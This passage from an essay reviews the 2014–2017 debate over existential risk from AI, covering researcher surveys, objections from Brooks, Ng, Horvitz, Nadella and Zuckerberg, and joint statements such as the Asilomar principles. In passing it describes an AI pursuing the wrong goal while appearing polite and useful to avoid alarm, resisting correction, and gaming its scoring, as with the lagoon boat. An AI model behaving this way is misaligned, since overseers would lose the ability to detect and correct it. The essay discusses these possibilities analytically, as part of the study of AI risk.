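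Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni hadn't asked his respondents about a threat. Three-quarters of them expected superintelligence eventually, and Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", though an outcome can be bad on balance without anyone dying.

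Dafoe and Russell also warned against trusting an expert's sense that something is far away. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That case is unusual, though, and some physicists have made the opposite mistake since the 1950s by expecting useful power from nuclear fusion within a few decades.

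A larger survey in 2016 did ask about danger. Katja Grace and four colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median for a merely bad outcome was 10%. Nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted it to give less.

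This was the first AI Impacts survey, and it has the same weaknesses as the later ones. "Extremely bad" also covers disasters short of extinction, and about four in five of those asked did not reply. Respondents also gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within about 45 years. So the typical respondent thought the technology was decades away and carried a serious risk, two views that Etzioni had treated as contradictory.

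### When to start on a distant problem

*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It still called for research on the risk to begin right away, arguing that the work would take several decades, as dealing with climate change does.

For example, suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive within the next 100 years, is equally likely to arrive in any of them, and takes 30 years of research to make safe. If the research starts now, there is a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives before the research is finished. If it starts in 20 years, the chance is 50%.

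If Ng's second claim is right and nobody knows what such a system will look like, a year of early research might achieve only a tenth of what a later year would. Twenty years of early work would then save only two years of later work, and starting now would lower the chance of being too late only from 50% to 48%. People who agree about the date can therefore disagree about whether to start now, depending on how useful they think early work will be.

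Ng was right that much of the early research would miss its target. Much of it concerned agents whose goals a programmer writes down, and companies went on to build systems that learn from human text instead. But he was wrong that none of it could be productive. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about long-term safety, published a way to train an agent on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Companies later used that method to turn language models into helpful assistants.

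### Brooks on bad predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, made the fullest case about timing. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, published on 7 September 2017, he set out seven mistakes that he thought lay behind the "hysteria" about AI, which included fears that an AI with different values from ours might try to destroy us.

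One mistake is to infer a general ability from a single performance. A person who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The program that labelled the photo in 2017 could do neither. Another mistake, which MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (adapted from the essay) calls "exponentialism", is to assume that exponential growth will continue. The storage in a $400 iPod rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. On that trend it would have reached 160,000 by 2017, but the top iPhone had 256, because nobody needed to store more music than they would ever play. Brooks thought the sudden success of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was also no basis for extrapolation, because it was "an isolated event" that followed thirty years of work.

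His other objections include one like Khlaaf's, that a machine of unlimited power is a kind of magic and nobody can refute claims about magic. He also argued that new technology spreads slowly wherever it needs hardware. For example, American bombers built in 1962 were still flying, and he had seen factories running software from 1990.

Brooks's most relevant point about extinction is that superintelligence would not take anyone by surprise. He wrote that annoying machines would come first, then grumpy ones, then somewhat belligerent ones, and only then evil superintelligences, and that people would adapt along the way. This is a good reply to the scenario in which a superintelligence suddenly appears in an otherwise unchanged world. It is a weaker reply to the misalignment argument, because Brooks expected the warning to come as bad temper. A system with the wrong goal could be polite and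 useful at every stage, and a capable one would have a reason to behave that way.

### How the timing claims have fared

Etzioni's respondents have been right so far. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and March 2026 passed without it. The reasons people gave for thinking it distant have held up less well. Researchers soon found at least one of the ideas that Ng said were missing, since language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. Any current chatbot can answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees, and deep learning's success did not remain an isolated event. Grace's respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by about 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them in late 2022. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years.

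Brooks was more accurate about hardware. Musk has missed deadlines for his Optimus robot, as Brooks would have predicted. Ng's estimate of "hundreds of years" may still prove correct, but few researchers would now give it as their best guess.

### Whether people would keep control

The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reported in January 2015 that Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, did not expect people to lose control of AI. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said in a video about an award he had won. His reason was that people would be "very proactive" about how they used AI systems. That same week Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wrote on Reddit that he couldn't understand people who weren't concerned, which seemed to contradict Horvitz.

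They disagreed less than it seemed. Horvitz had just signed the open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. He had also conceived a century-long Stanford study of AI, and his 2014 plan for it lists the rise of superintelligences that don't act as people wish among the subjects to investigate. He expected a good outcome partly because he expected people to do this work, so his confidence is no reason to skip it. He did not explain the hard part, which is how anyone would control a system more capable than its makers.

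Satya Nadella made a similar argument in his joint interview with Gates in September 2017. He said people still make, and can answer for, many design decisions even in a system that teaches itself. "Control is a choice," VentureBeat quotes him as saying. Later that month, at an event in New York, he called Musk's concern a "worthy discussion" (eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Downplays Elon Musk's Worries About AI* (2017)). In February 2018 he complained that people in technology "abdicate control" when they talk as if our best hope were to become domesticated cats (Redmond Magazine's *Nadella* (2018)).

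Nadella was right that nothing forces companies to build a dangerous system. But his examples of what designers can control were bias and bad data, which people can correct after they find them. People can choose to control a system as long as it accepts correction. The third and fourth premises are about whether a superintelligence would accept it, and he didn't discuss either. He also spoke as though "we" were a single decision-maker, but one careful company cannot choose for its rivals. In 2023 he told CBS that runaway AI, "if it happens, is a real problem" (Fortune (2023)).

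Etzioni had a more precise objection. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him saying the dystopian vision is wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program, for example, plays brilliantly but never decides to do anything else. This objection challenges the fourth premise, and it is a sound reason to think that a very capable system need not act on its own. It is less reassuring now that companies sell agents for their ability to act on their own.

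### Whether the warnings did harm

During a live question session on 23 July 2017, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Musk's speech to the governors. Zuckerberg said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". He also urged people to be careful about what they build and how others will use it (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*). His main example of what AI could do, quoted in Dazed, was to prevent deaths in car accidents.

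Musk answered on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post praising recent progress in AI and mentioning a Facebook paper that had won a prize. In *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, Vanian (2017) took this as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject well enough. Vanian also quoted Pedro Domingos, who wrote *The Master Algorithm*, as saying that many researchers had tried to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers without making "a dent".

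None of the three men gave a reason to think the danger was real or imaginary. Zuckerberg's point about car accidents is a good argument against slowing down AI that drives cars. It counts against slowing AI in general only if the chance of catastrophe is small enough, which he didn't address. Dafoe and Russell had already answered the complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI. They wrote that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down has not forgotten that it makes electricity.

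The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had made a more careful case against the warnings. It gives an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanized looms in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2016) announced in January that its 2015 award had gone to a "loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who raised fears of an AI apocalypse. They won 27% of a public vote against nine other nominees, including the states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite and that few people invested as much in AI research as Musk. He objected that talk of "summoning the demon" frightens the public and politicians, who may then withdraw support for research.

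This prediction failed. The computing power used to train leading models kept growing as fast as before. In one case alarm about AI even sped up that growth, through OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found a month before the award. Atkinson might fairly say that his worry was premature, because by 2026 fear of AI was contributing to serious proposals for a slowdown. But a slowdown does harm only if the warnings are wrong, and ITIF did not examine whether they were.

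### What people on both sides could sign

Some people looked for statements that optimists and pessimists could both accept. The Future of Life Institute's open letter followed a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and over 8,000 people signed later. The signatories included Hawking and Musk, as well as Horvitz, Etzioni and LeCun.

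They could all sign the letter because its request was so modest. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". It mentions the end of disease and poverty as possible benefits. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, although an attached list of research topics includes the control of very capable systems. The letter is therefore evidence that leading researchers thought the third premise worth studying, not that they expected a catastrophe. Some critics still called the research agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) "vigorously contest" in a paper with the same title as the letter.

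Horvitz's Stanford study published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), in September 2016. The panel, which also included Etzioni, looked at eight areas of city life, such as transport and health care. On extinction, it said only that it had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat". Its reason was that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own, or was likely to soon. The panel was considering the years up to about 2030, so its finding neither supports nor contradicts Bostrom's argument, which set no date.

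The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published that October, described an intelligence explosion and acknowledged that some people feared it could end in human extinction. The report agreed with the industry experts consulted for it that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that the fear should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the government should do much the same things whether or not the fear was justified, namely deal with existing safety and security problems and fund long-term research. This was a reasonable position in 2016, but it no longer works once the two cases call for different policies, as they do when a government has to decide whether to let a company train a more dangerous model.

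Of these four documents, only the Asilomar Principles state a position on existential risk itself. Researchers and others drew up the 23 principles at the conference in January 2017 where Musk and Bostrom shared a panel, and kept only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. One principle is that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their "expected impact". That phrase made agreement easier, because someone who thinks the probability is close to zero can accept the principle and conclude that almost no planning is needed. Another principle is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. Musk and Hawking endorsed the list.

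### From goals to malice

Most people learned of this debate from the news, which often illustrated it with film robots. The BBC's report on Horvitz has stills from *Ex Machina* and an *Avengers* film and mentions *Terminator Genisys*. It also says Hawking warned about "conscious machines", although its quotes from him don't mention consciousness. GeekWire summed up the Stanford report as a reason to put away "Terminator" nightmares. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) has a headline about Musk comparing AI to killer robots, though ITIF had listed the campaign against killer robots as a separate nominee.

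Even careful reporters missed the point about goals. Vanian wrote that Musk feared AI could lead to war "if used unethically", but nobody uses the AI unethically in the example Vanian then quoted, a version of Musk's story about the AI that starts a war to raise the value of an investment.

Musk and Ng did this as well as the press. Musk had talked about demons and *Terminator*, and he told the governors that people wouldn't react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people", which The Spinoff reported as a warning of a robot uprising. When the interviewer in May 2015 asked Ng about "destructive" AI, he answered that in hundreds of years a computer might "turn evil". In 2017 he told Stanford Graduate School of Business that there was no clear path to AI becoming sentient.

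The argument is much easier to dismiss when it is treated as being about malice instead of goals. The lack of any path to sentience would be a good reply if a machine had to become conscious and hate us, but as Dafoe and Russell pointed out, the risk does not depend on any "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". A VentureBeat columnist wrote in 2017 that code "can't do anything except what a human asked". The boat that circled the lagoon had already shown that a program can do exactly what its scoring rewards without doing what people wanted.

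Ng's remarks about evil and sentience therefore missed the argument, as did Zuckerberg's comment that people can use any technology for good or bad, which concerns misuse. Horvitz and Nadella responded to its conclusion but did not address the reasons for it. Only three replies engaged with the argument. Etzioni distinguished intelligence from autonomy, Brooks expected superintelligent AI to arrive gradually, and Ng doubted that early research would be useful. All three replies depend on how AI develops, so a reader in 2017 could not have settled them by reasoning about *Superintelligence* alone.
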